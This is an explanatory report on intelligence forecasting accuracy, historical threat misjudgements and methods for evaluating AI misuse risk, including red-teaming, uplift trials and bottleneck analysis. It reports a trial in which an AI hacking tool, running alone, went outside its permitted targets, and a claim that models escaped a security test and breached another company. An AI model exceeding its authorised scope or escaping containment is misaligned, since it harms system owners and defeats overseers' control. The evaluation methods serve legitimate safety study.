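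A red team is a group that plays the adversary or argues against the prevailing view. (The term also refers to testers who try to make an AI model misbehave, which is a different job.) There are no good tests of how red teams affect forecasts either. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on individuals. People naturally find reasons for the explanation they favour, but the National Academies note that they can produce contrary reasons if required to, and that a procedure requiring this helped doctors make better use of what they knew. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which people dismissed conflicting evidence less readily after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. These results make it plausible that a red team would help, but they might not carry over to a group with an assigned role. Colleagues may, for instance, discount objections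 they know the group was told to raise.

### Training in probability

Brief training has a better record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on a four-year series of forecasting tournaments in which some volunteers took a course lasting less than an hour. Their Brier scores were consistently 6 to 11 per cent better than the control group's, a difference that would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The course covered common biases, how to extend trends from data and how to use base rates. Most ACH users in the tribe experiment ignored base rates.

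Intelligence analysts can also benefit from training. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, analysts judged the probability of two alternatives in eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent chose the alternative they had rated more probable in all eight. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning, 83 per cent did. The lesson used tree diagrams that sort cases into groups, which many people find easier than combining percentages. The analysts became more consistent, but this does not show that they would forecast real events better.

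### Numbers instead of words

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose when they express probabilities in words. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and rounded each one to the middle of the range that a verbal expression covers. For example, if "we assess" means only "more likely than not", a forecast of 95 per cent becomes 75 per cent. The table gives the average increase in error after rounding, measured by Brier score.

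| Rounded to | All forecasters | Top 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official American terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, such as "we assess" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Using the official terms makes most forecasters only slightly less accurate, so an agency that used its yardstick strictly would gain only slightly by switching to numbers. Vaguer language reduces accuracy far more, especially for the best forecasters. Their errors grow by such large percentages partly because they were so small to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it does not happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 per cent raises the squared error to 0.0625, 156 times as large. A few extreme questions also pull up the average increase. The median increase in error for the top forecasters was 142 per cent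 with two categories and 1.7 per cent with the official terms.

The calculation assumes that readers know which range each term covers. Many don't, so using words instead of numbers probably reduces accuracy more in practice than calculated. But the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts over several years. Also, no one randomly assigned forecasters to use words or numbers.

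These averages don't show that the official terms are too coarse for rare attacks. A one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-25 chance both count as "remote" on the British scale, although the second is 40 times as high and might justify much more spending on defences.

### Averaging and recalibration

Averaging several forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose one analyst gives an event a 20 per cent chance and another gives it 60 per cent. If it happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the squared error of their averaged forecast, 40 per cent, is 0.36. If it does not happen, their squared errors average 0.20, and the averaged forecast's is 0.16. An averaged forecast can never have a worse Brier score than the average of the individual scores, although the best individual may score better.

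In the tribe experiment, adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Some of the improvement came only from extreme answers cancelling out, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But as the group grew, the analysts' averages also came closer to ranking the tribes correctly, while averages of random numbers did not. In Karvetski and colleagues' experiment, averaged judgements were more accurate before people used ACH than afterwards.

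Averaging analysts' estimates cannot remove an error they all share. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant code-named Curveball made up claims about the country's biological weapons. Averaging the estimates of analysts who all believed him would not have corrected the error.

Recalibration corrects a consistent bias after the analysts have made their forecasts. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, so Mandel and Barnes made their forecasts more extreme with this formula:

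t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one and a sets the strength of the correction. When a is 1 nothing changes, and values above 1 move forecasts away from 50 per cent. The best value for the Canadian forecasts was 2.2. A forecast of 0.75 then becomes 0.75^2.2 / (0.75^2.2 + 0.25^2.2), which is 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.047), or about 0.92. The correction cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates of events from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. When Mandel and Barnes moved each corrected forecast to the nearest point on the analysts' own nine-point scale, the gap was still only 4.6 points.

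These figures probably overstate the improvement, because Mandel and Barnes chose the value of a using the same forecasts on which they measured it. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own records. The officials in Friedman's survey were overconfident and would need the opposite correction; the Canadian one would turn their 90 per cent into 99. The nine-point version also changes a one-in-ten forecast to zero, which may improve the average score but would be a dangerous way to report a small chance of a catastrophic attack. Customers who already allow for an agency's caution would also need to know about the change, or they would correct the forecasts a second time.

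The Good Judgment Project combined several of these methods. It pooled many people's forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 percent.

### Making the reasoning visible

Another argument for structured techniques does not depend on accuracy. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends the method for controversial issues because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgement. A manager can dispute a particular rating in the matrix, whereas it is harder to find a specific point to dispute in an analyst's intuition or an average of 50 opinions.

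The tribe experiment supports part of this defence. Dhami and colleagues could check the final conclusion against the working for all 25 ACH users, but for only 16 of the controls. However, nine ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, so a manager who assumed that the matrix had produced the conclusion would often have been wrong. All 16 controls reached conclusions that matched their working. Only one ACH user applied the rating scale in the same way throughout, perhaps because the method never defines "consistent" precisely.

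A careful manager could catch such mismatches and send the work back, but the experiment did not include that step. Heuer also argued that ACH helps colleagues discuss their disagreements, but the evidence for this is thin. In a 2008 study of nine three-person student groups that used a shared version of ACH, confirmation bias remained in every group, and the study had no comparison group working without ACH.

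## How did earlier warnings about war, terrorism and new weapons turn out?

Analysts can misjudge an actor's intent, misjudge its capability, or wrongly infer one from the other. In 1973 Israeli analysts saw the Egyptian and Syrian armies gathering but misread their intent. In 2002 American agencies concluded that Iraq had weapons it did not have. Experts who forecast terrorism with weapons of mass destruction were right that some groups wanted to kill on a huge scale but overestimated those groups' ability. In 2022 American agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine but overestimated the Russian army. People remember these cases mostly because somebody was badly wrong, so the cases show how errors arise but not how often.

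### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israel's director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, had warned of war only at about 4.30 that morning, and he expected it to start at 6 p.m. He had earlier assured the army that he could always give it enough notice to call up its reserves, and the army's defence plans relied on this. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that he had no grounds for the promise.

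Ze'ira's analysts had received many warnings and knew that the forces along the front lines were larger than ever. But they explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. The day before the attack, they still rated the probability of war as "low". They relied on what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

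American analysts made a similar mistake. They believed that the Arab armies were too weak to attack, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), and did not consider that leaders might risk defeat for a political goal. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, and a limited military success could force Israel to negotiate. In terms of Singer's formula, the analysts inferred intent from capability instead of estimating it separately.

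Five of the six senior Israeli specialists on Egypt and Syria disagreed and thought war was certain or highly likely, but the country's leaders saw only the intelligence branch's single estimate. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions whether the conception was to blame, and points out that nobody can plan operations without working assumptions. But the leaders would have been better placed to question this assumption if they had known how many specialists doubted the estimate.

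### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 American agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, possessed biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate, concluded in its *Case Study* that these assessments were "all wrong".

The agencies had begun with a reasonable hypothesis. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors and had not accounted for all his stocks. The agencies had also underestimated him once. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer to having one.

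The panel found that the hypothesis gradually became a presumption, and analysts started to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. With that reasoning, almost nothing Iraq said or did could have counted against the theory. A later review for the CIA found that analysts had also relied heavily on old information, from before late 1998.

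The agencies were closer to the truth about what Saddam wanted. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that he wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. The Americans inferred that he was already armed because he was hostile and had a history of deception, whereas the Israelis had inferred from their enemy's weakness that it did not want war.

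### The Lugar survey

Forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological) are easier to check when they include dates and probabilities. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. The table gives the median estimates, with means in brackets, from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005).

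| Event | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Outcome by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) | None |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) | None |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) | No clear case |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) | None |

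The chemical forecast is the hardest to judge. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosives caused most of the deaths. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, but the United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, not terrorists.

If none of the four events happened, the median ten-year forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.066, slightly better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074. A good score is weak evidence of skill when the events are rare, as they are here. If the chlorine bombs count as a major chemical attack, the experts' score worsens to 0.241. Some individuals did much worse than the median. Four of the 79 who answered the ten-year nuclear question were certain that an attack would happen.

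In December 2009, a writer at the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) wrote that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. That is too harsh a test of the individual estimates, since an event with a 10 per cent chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

The weakest number was the one that sounded most alarming. Lugar put the combined risk of any such attack as high as 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten, although he had not asked the experts for a combined figure. He warned that nobody could simply multiply the separate risks, because they were not independent. Yet his figures are close to what that calculation gives:

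- Five years: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48 per cent
- Ten years: 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67 per cent

The combined risk is lower if the conditions that make one kind of attack likely also favour the others. It could be as low as the largest single risk, which was 25 per cent over five years and 40 per cent over ten. Other writers nevertheless repeated the higher figure of 50 per cent. A Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) review of works that cite the survey quotes a 2005 thesis that attributes this figure to "some of the nation's leading experts".

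Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea, which first tested one in 2006, is the only country that could count as a new nuclear state since the survey. Most experts expected one or two within five years, which was about right, but their forecasts for longer periods were far too high. Sixty-nine of 77 expected at least two within ten years, and 60 of 63 expected at least two within twenty. Lugar chose experts whose opinions he respected rather than a random sample, and 79 per cent of them thought their governments spent too little on preventing proliferation, while none thought they spent too much.

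### The 2008 commission

In *World at Risk*, published in December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by the US Congress, forecast that terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. It repeated its main forecast in a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*.

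The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that one of the commissioners, Henry Sokolski, said the government estimate behind this warning could cover a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Most people who heard the warning probably imagined a catastrophe. The chairman, Bob Graham, pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.

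No terrorist attack with such a weapon caused mass casualties between the forecast and the end of 2013. In April and May 2013, however, two Americans sent letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and others. Nobody died, and both senders were trying to get someone else blamed. The commission had set no minimum number of deaths, so the forecast came true if these letters count as terrorist attacks with a biological weapon, but it failed if it meant an attack with mass casualties, as the headlines suggested. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission never explained, in over 100 pages, how it had reached "more likely than not".

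### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The forecasters had good reason to believe that some groups wanted mass casualties. The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents around Tokyo, but apparently harmed nobody.

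Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on other researchers' interviews with cult members, some of whom were in prison. Bleek stresses the cult's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and find hard to write down. The head of its programme had scientific training but not this kind of experience with bacteria. The cult also started and dropped projects on its leader's whims, and attacked without evidence that its materials worked. Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, later obstacles would have stopped it instead.

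A list of a group's assets can therefore give a misleading picture of its capability. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) reports that the political scientist John Mueller counted 20 steps terrorists would have to complete to build a nuclear weapon from scratch. Even a group with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step would have only a 12 per cent chance of completing all 20. This calculation underestimates the chances of a group that can repeat a failed step, and Aum did persist after its failures. It eventually turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, a terrible crime but far short of the apocalypse it wanted.

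It is uncertain how reassuring Aum's failed biological attacks should be. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be much harder than many people had claimed. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suggest but attributes much of Aum's failure to bungling, which a more competent group might avoid. The authorities also missed the biological attacks at the time. Neighbours complained of a smell from one of Aum's buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Other failed attempts may have gone unrecorded.

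### Did prevention work, or has the attack not come yet?

Defenders of the warnings can argue that governments listened and prevented the attacks, but this explains why the attacks did not happen only if governments did much more than the experts expected. Under a programme that Lugar helped to create in 1991, the United States and Russia destroyed thousands of nuclear warheads, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all of theirs. The experts knew about these achievements when they answered, and Lugar described them in the same document as the forecasts. The experts' probabilities should also have allowed for future prevention.

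Successful prevention often leaves evidence. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in secret, which supports the view that prevention limited the number of nuclear states. For terrorism, the equivalent would be a record of police stopping plotters who were close to having a working weapon. Aum is a weaker example. Japanese police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, and the cult, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities but later rebuilt them.

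The 2008 commission made this argument harder to test by forecasting an attack unless the world acted decisively, without defining how much action would be enough. An attack would have proved it right, and if none came, it could credit decisive action. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) opened its follow-up report with the same warning more than a year later, so it evidently did not think the danger had passed.

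An attack after the deadline would not make a dated forecast correct, which weakens the defence that a single catastrophe would prove the warnings right. Graham Allison, a member of the 2008 commission who had also answered Lugar's survey, wrote in 1995 that there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended, unless governments acted. In 2004 he thought such an attack more likely than not within the next ten years. The Cato Institute notes that he repeated this forecast in 2006, again giving a period of ten years.

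A late attack would still be evidence about the underlying risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an attack at 70 per cent per decade and another puts it at 5 per cent, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. After a decade without an attack, the chance that the second forecaster is right rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. After another decade without one, it is 91 per cent. If an attack comes in the third decade, the first forecaster becomes the more likely to be right, with a 58 per cent chance. One attack would change the observer's view a great deal, but a forecast of 25 per cent per decade would have fitted the three decades better than either.

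People can also support precautions without believing the high forecasts. A 2 per cent chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which may justify considerable spending.

### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

Russian troops began gathering near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, supposedly for training. Egypt had given the same explanation in 1973, but this time American agencies had better evidence of intent. According to the Taipei Times (2026), they received intelligence that Vladimir Putin might use a speech in April to make the case for war, and President Biden telephoned him about it. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, testified that the invasion in February 2022 followed the plan the agencies had expected (CQ Congressional Transcripts, *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats*, 2022).

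Biden had made some of the intelligence public in the hope of deterring Putin. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, says this helped counter Russian disinformation and unite NATO, but it did not stop the invasion.

The agencies did much worse at predicting how the war would go. Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, which he called "a bad assessment on my part" (Associated Press, *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit*, 2022). Senators also criticised the agencies for overrating Russian morale, training and junior leadership (Magnier, *US spy chiefs defend Russia-Ukraine intelligence, say China even tougher*). Independent experts made similar errors. A contributor to the defence website War on the Rocks lists some of the explanations they gave, including falsified reports inside the Russian army and an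 invasion plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine.

An invader's capability depends partly on the defenders' intent, because it can do less when they are determined to resist. The agencies judged Putin's intent correctly but misjudged the Ukrainians'. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, O'Brien and Eliot Cohen argue that this pessimism about Ukraine's chances restricted military aid before the invasion and made some allies hesitate to send advanced weapons afterwards.

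### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack through computer networks that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Others had used similar phrases since the early 1990s. Panetta gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his warning for accuracy, but no attack on the United States matched his description in the following decade.

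Hackers did serious damage in other ways. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine, which spread to companies around the world. The American government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In May 2021 a criminal gang's ransom attack led the operator of a major American fuel pipeline to shut it down for several days.

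The warnings were right that essential services were vulnerable and that some attackers could disrupt them. They did not predict well what attackers wanted. Attackers usually wanted money, secrets or an advantage in an existing conflict. A government able to cause mass destruction in the United States also had to consider American retaliation.

### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means exaggerating how likely or how harmful a threat is. Stigler, who taught at the US Naval War College, argues that officials have little to gain from avoiding it. If a government stays calm about a danger that turns out to be small, nobody celebrates this "quiet success". The penalty for missing a real attack can be severe. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission recommended removing the army's chief of staff, Ze'ira, and Ze'ira's head of research. People who warn of attacks that never come seldom face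 an inquiry. Iraq was an exception because the false warning preceded a war.

Experts have exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons for decades. President Kennedy thought there might be "ten, fifteen, twenty" nuclear states by 1964, but there were five. Repetition can make a threat seem more certain than officials have claimed. Stigler recalls that the Bush administration suggested Iraq might be developing weapons of mass destruction, and that by the invasion most Americans believed it already had them.

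Stigler offers a checklist of sceptical questions about an adversary's intent and ability, and admits that he deliberately biased it against alarm. It might have helped in 2002, when analysts needed to question whether Iraq had the weapons at all. But it could have done harm in 1973, because one of the questions is whether the adversary fears that its attack would fail, and Israeli analysts were reassured by their answer to that question.

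## How can it be judged what AI lets an attacker do?

American analysts in 2002 could not examine the weapons they thought Iraq had, but people judging AI misuse can test the same models an attacker would use. The results are still hard to interpret. A model that can do something harmful may help an attacker no more than a search engine would, or may help a professional but not a beginner. Testers may also miss abilities that an attacker later finds. The best evidence comes from trials that compare people who have a model with similar people who do not, but a trial of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

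### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about a possible misuse: whether the system can do it at all (plausibility), how well the system does it compared with other means (performance), and whether anyone does it in practice (observed use). Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get people's passwords or money, shows how researchers answer each question.

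Testers known as red-teamers check whether a misuse is plausible by acting as an attacker would. For example, they ask the model for a phishing email, perhaps disguising the purpose if it refuses. One usable email is enough to show that the misuse is plausible. By 2023 researchers had shown that language models could write phishing emails.

Failing a test is much weaker evidence than passing one, because testers may not have found the way to draw the ability out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. A model that fails at first may succeed with a better-worded request, extra software tools or more attempts. In one experiment, models did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 3 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who allows five attempts has only a 14 per cent chance of seeing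 it succeed, but an attacker who makes 100 has a 95 per cent chance.

Testers can reduce this problem by training the model further on the harmful task. If the model still fails, the ordinary version probably can't do the task either. Testers can also leave a safety margin by assuming that a model that nearly succeeds might be able to do the task. A company's own staff often know best how to get the most out of its model, but they may be reluctant to find a reason to delay its release.

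At the performance stage, researchers measure quality, reliability and cost. They may use a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) or run an experiment. Kreps and Kriner tested whether someone could use AI to fake public opinion by sending AI-written and human-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI-written ones only a few per cent less often. For phishing, Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding AI-written emails to the fake ones that companies already send to train their staff. Heiding and colleagues compared costs and found that automated phishing needs a large initial outlay but would often make a profit, especially for gangs with many targets.

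These tests can measure the wrong thing. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, how convincing AI emails are is a poor measure of their value to those scammers. Ethics also limits what can be tested, since nobody can responsibly give a propaganda agency a new model to see what it does with it.

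Investigators look for evidence of actual use in AI companies' logs, criminal forums and incident databases. AI companies have found hackers using their models for phishing and researching victims. But the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise in attacks until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails had probably not been limiting the number of attacks.

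These figures count attacks, so they would not show a scammer replacing emails they wrote themselves with AI ones, or stealing more with the same number of attacks. Developers also cannot monitor models that people download and run on their own computers, and the attackers who avoid detection may differ from those investigators find. Past use may be a poor guide to how newer models will be misused. Still, real cases can correct a mistaken idea of who will misuse a technology. In the 1980s American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

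### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with only the usual tools, such as a search engine. If they assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran such a trial with 40 penetration testers, people who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code, an AI programming tool, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network, and experts scored each weakness the testers found from 1 to 8 points. The researchers also ran the model once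 without a human.

| Result | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 (one run) |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The size of the uplift depends on which measure is used. Among the same 40 people, those with the model scored about 2.5 times as much on average as those without it, but they were 4.3 times as likely to reach the internal network, which outsiders cannot access directly. Many trials report odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds of reaching the internal network were 10.5 times as high with the model.

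*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Comparing these results can show what the people contribute. In the penetration test, the model alone outscored the average person who used it, but most of those people reached the internal network and the model alone never did. One run of the model alone is too few to show that it could not have got in.

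A trial can also find "no significant uplift" when the model makes a dangerous difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the group without the model may secretly use AI, which shrinks the difference between the groups, and that many trials are too small. Suppose a model raises the success rate at a hard task from 5 to 15 per cent. With 20 people in each group, the expected result is one success without the model and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck. A trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

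Readers also need to check what a study means by "uplift". According to the same guidelines, the American research organisation RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance, the British government's AI institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over another.

### Profiles of attackers

All 40 penetration testers broke into the outer part of the network. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much the model would help a complete beginner, or a government team with its own specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of people by comparing several kinds of novice with experts and with models working alone.

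*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which attacker the test represents. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 AI developers as they stood in April 2026. The company Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Two companies could report different results for the same danger only because they assumed different attackers.

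Zhang describes each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The table shows the levels for two invented attackers.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Runs their own model | Builds tools around models |
| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Knows the basic concepts |
| Organisation | Works alone | A few people, informal leader |
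| Equipment | Access through an institution | Controls its own |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

Someone might call both the researcher and the criminals "moderately capable", but they need different tests. The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps trained scientists with planning. The criminals know little about their target, so their test should measure whether the model helps them research it faster. An attacker's budget also matters. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text, which costs more, so earlier tests with small budgets underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

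The levels can be hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, but puts them at the level of people who run their own models.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's distance from harm to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible. The rungs are what the attacker needs to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and access, and AI can supply some of them. With that help, a state that lacked only those rungs may reach the gate, while a novice may still be far from it. CSIS wants testers to name the attacker and the harm, identify the barrier that AI weakens, and report what human help the attacker would still need and which physical obstacles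 remain.

### Bottleneck analysis

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that AI helps with only some of them. The ladder is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that every added rung brings the attacker closer to the top. AI changes the outcome most where it makes the step that was stopping the attacker easier or cheaper. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a gang has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first two but only a 5 per cent chance of completing the third. Its overall chance of success is about 4 per cent. If AI makes the first step certain, the overall chance rises only to 4.5 per cent. If AI instead raises the chance of completing the third step to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 40 per cent.

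Bottleneck analysis is a way to find that step. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied it to hacking in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff. They used these and records of past breaches to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malicious software. They divided attacks into seven stages, from reconnaissance (studying the target) to the final theft or damage.

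To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the working days and money that a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each stage of 13 major attacks, such as NotPetya, without AI. They converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total. "Weaponisation", which includes developing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36 per cent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 per cent. Installation on the victim's systems took only 3 per cent.

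On these averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut the cost of an attack by 18 per cent, while one that made installation free would cut it by only 3 per cent.

The effort a stage takes can still be a misleading guide to what stops an attacker. A stage that is easy for a Google expert may be impossible for a beginner, so each attacker profile needs its own analysis. The 12,000 attempts show where attackers tried to use AI, but not how much it helped.

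The team then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model 50 hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11 of them, but only 6 per cent of those that involved exploiting software weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks and did not yet make new kinds possible. This result is now more dated than the method. CSIS reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a security test by exploiting a previously unknown weakness, then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

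### The dispute over benchmarks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that benchmark scores do not measure real risk. They wrote 100 technical questions a hacker might ask a chatbot and put them to three leading models of the time. The models answered at least 90 per cent of the questions, and the best got 55 per cent right. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques and the user still needed technical knowledge. They also worry about wasted effort. A 2013 paper on how slightly altered images can fool AI has more than 18,000 citations, but they found a "striking absence" of documented cases of attackers using such methods to cause harm.

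The penetration trial partly supports them. The model working alone scored high without reaching the internal network, so its score overstated how far it could get. But the trial also shows that testing the model alone can understate the danger, because most people who used the same model did reach that network.

Defenders of benchmarks see them as an early warning. They argue that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, and that a change in technology or circumstances could suddenly make an unpopular method attractive. By the time investigators observe serious harm, it may be too late to prevent it. The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download because, as Zhang stresses, developers cannot take them back.

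Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers cannot test everything and should start with the abilities that attackers are likely to adopt and that could do the most harm. Choosing those abilities requires a prediction that the defenders think nobody can make reliably. A reasonable compromise is to use benchmarks widely, because they are cheap to run, and follow up high scores with more realistic tests before concluding that the danger is real. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that such tests may not confirm a benchmark's alarming result.

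Low scores are less reassuring, because testers may have failed to elicit everything the model can do. Even extensive testing may not settle how much a model would help an attacker. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

### How long a finding of "no uplift" lasts

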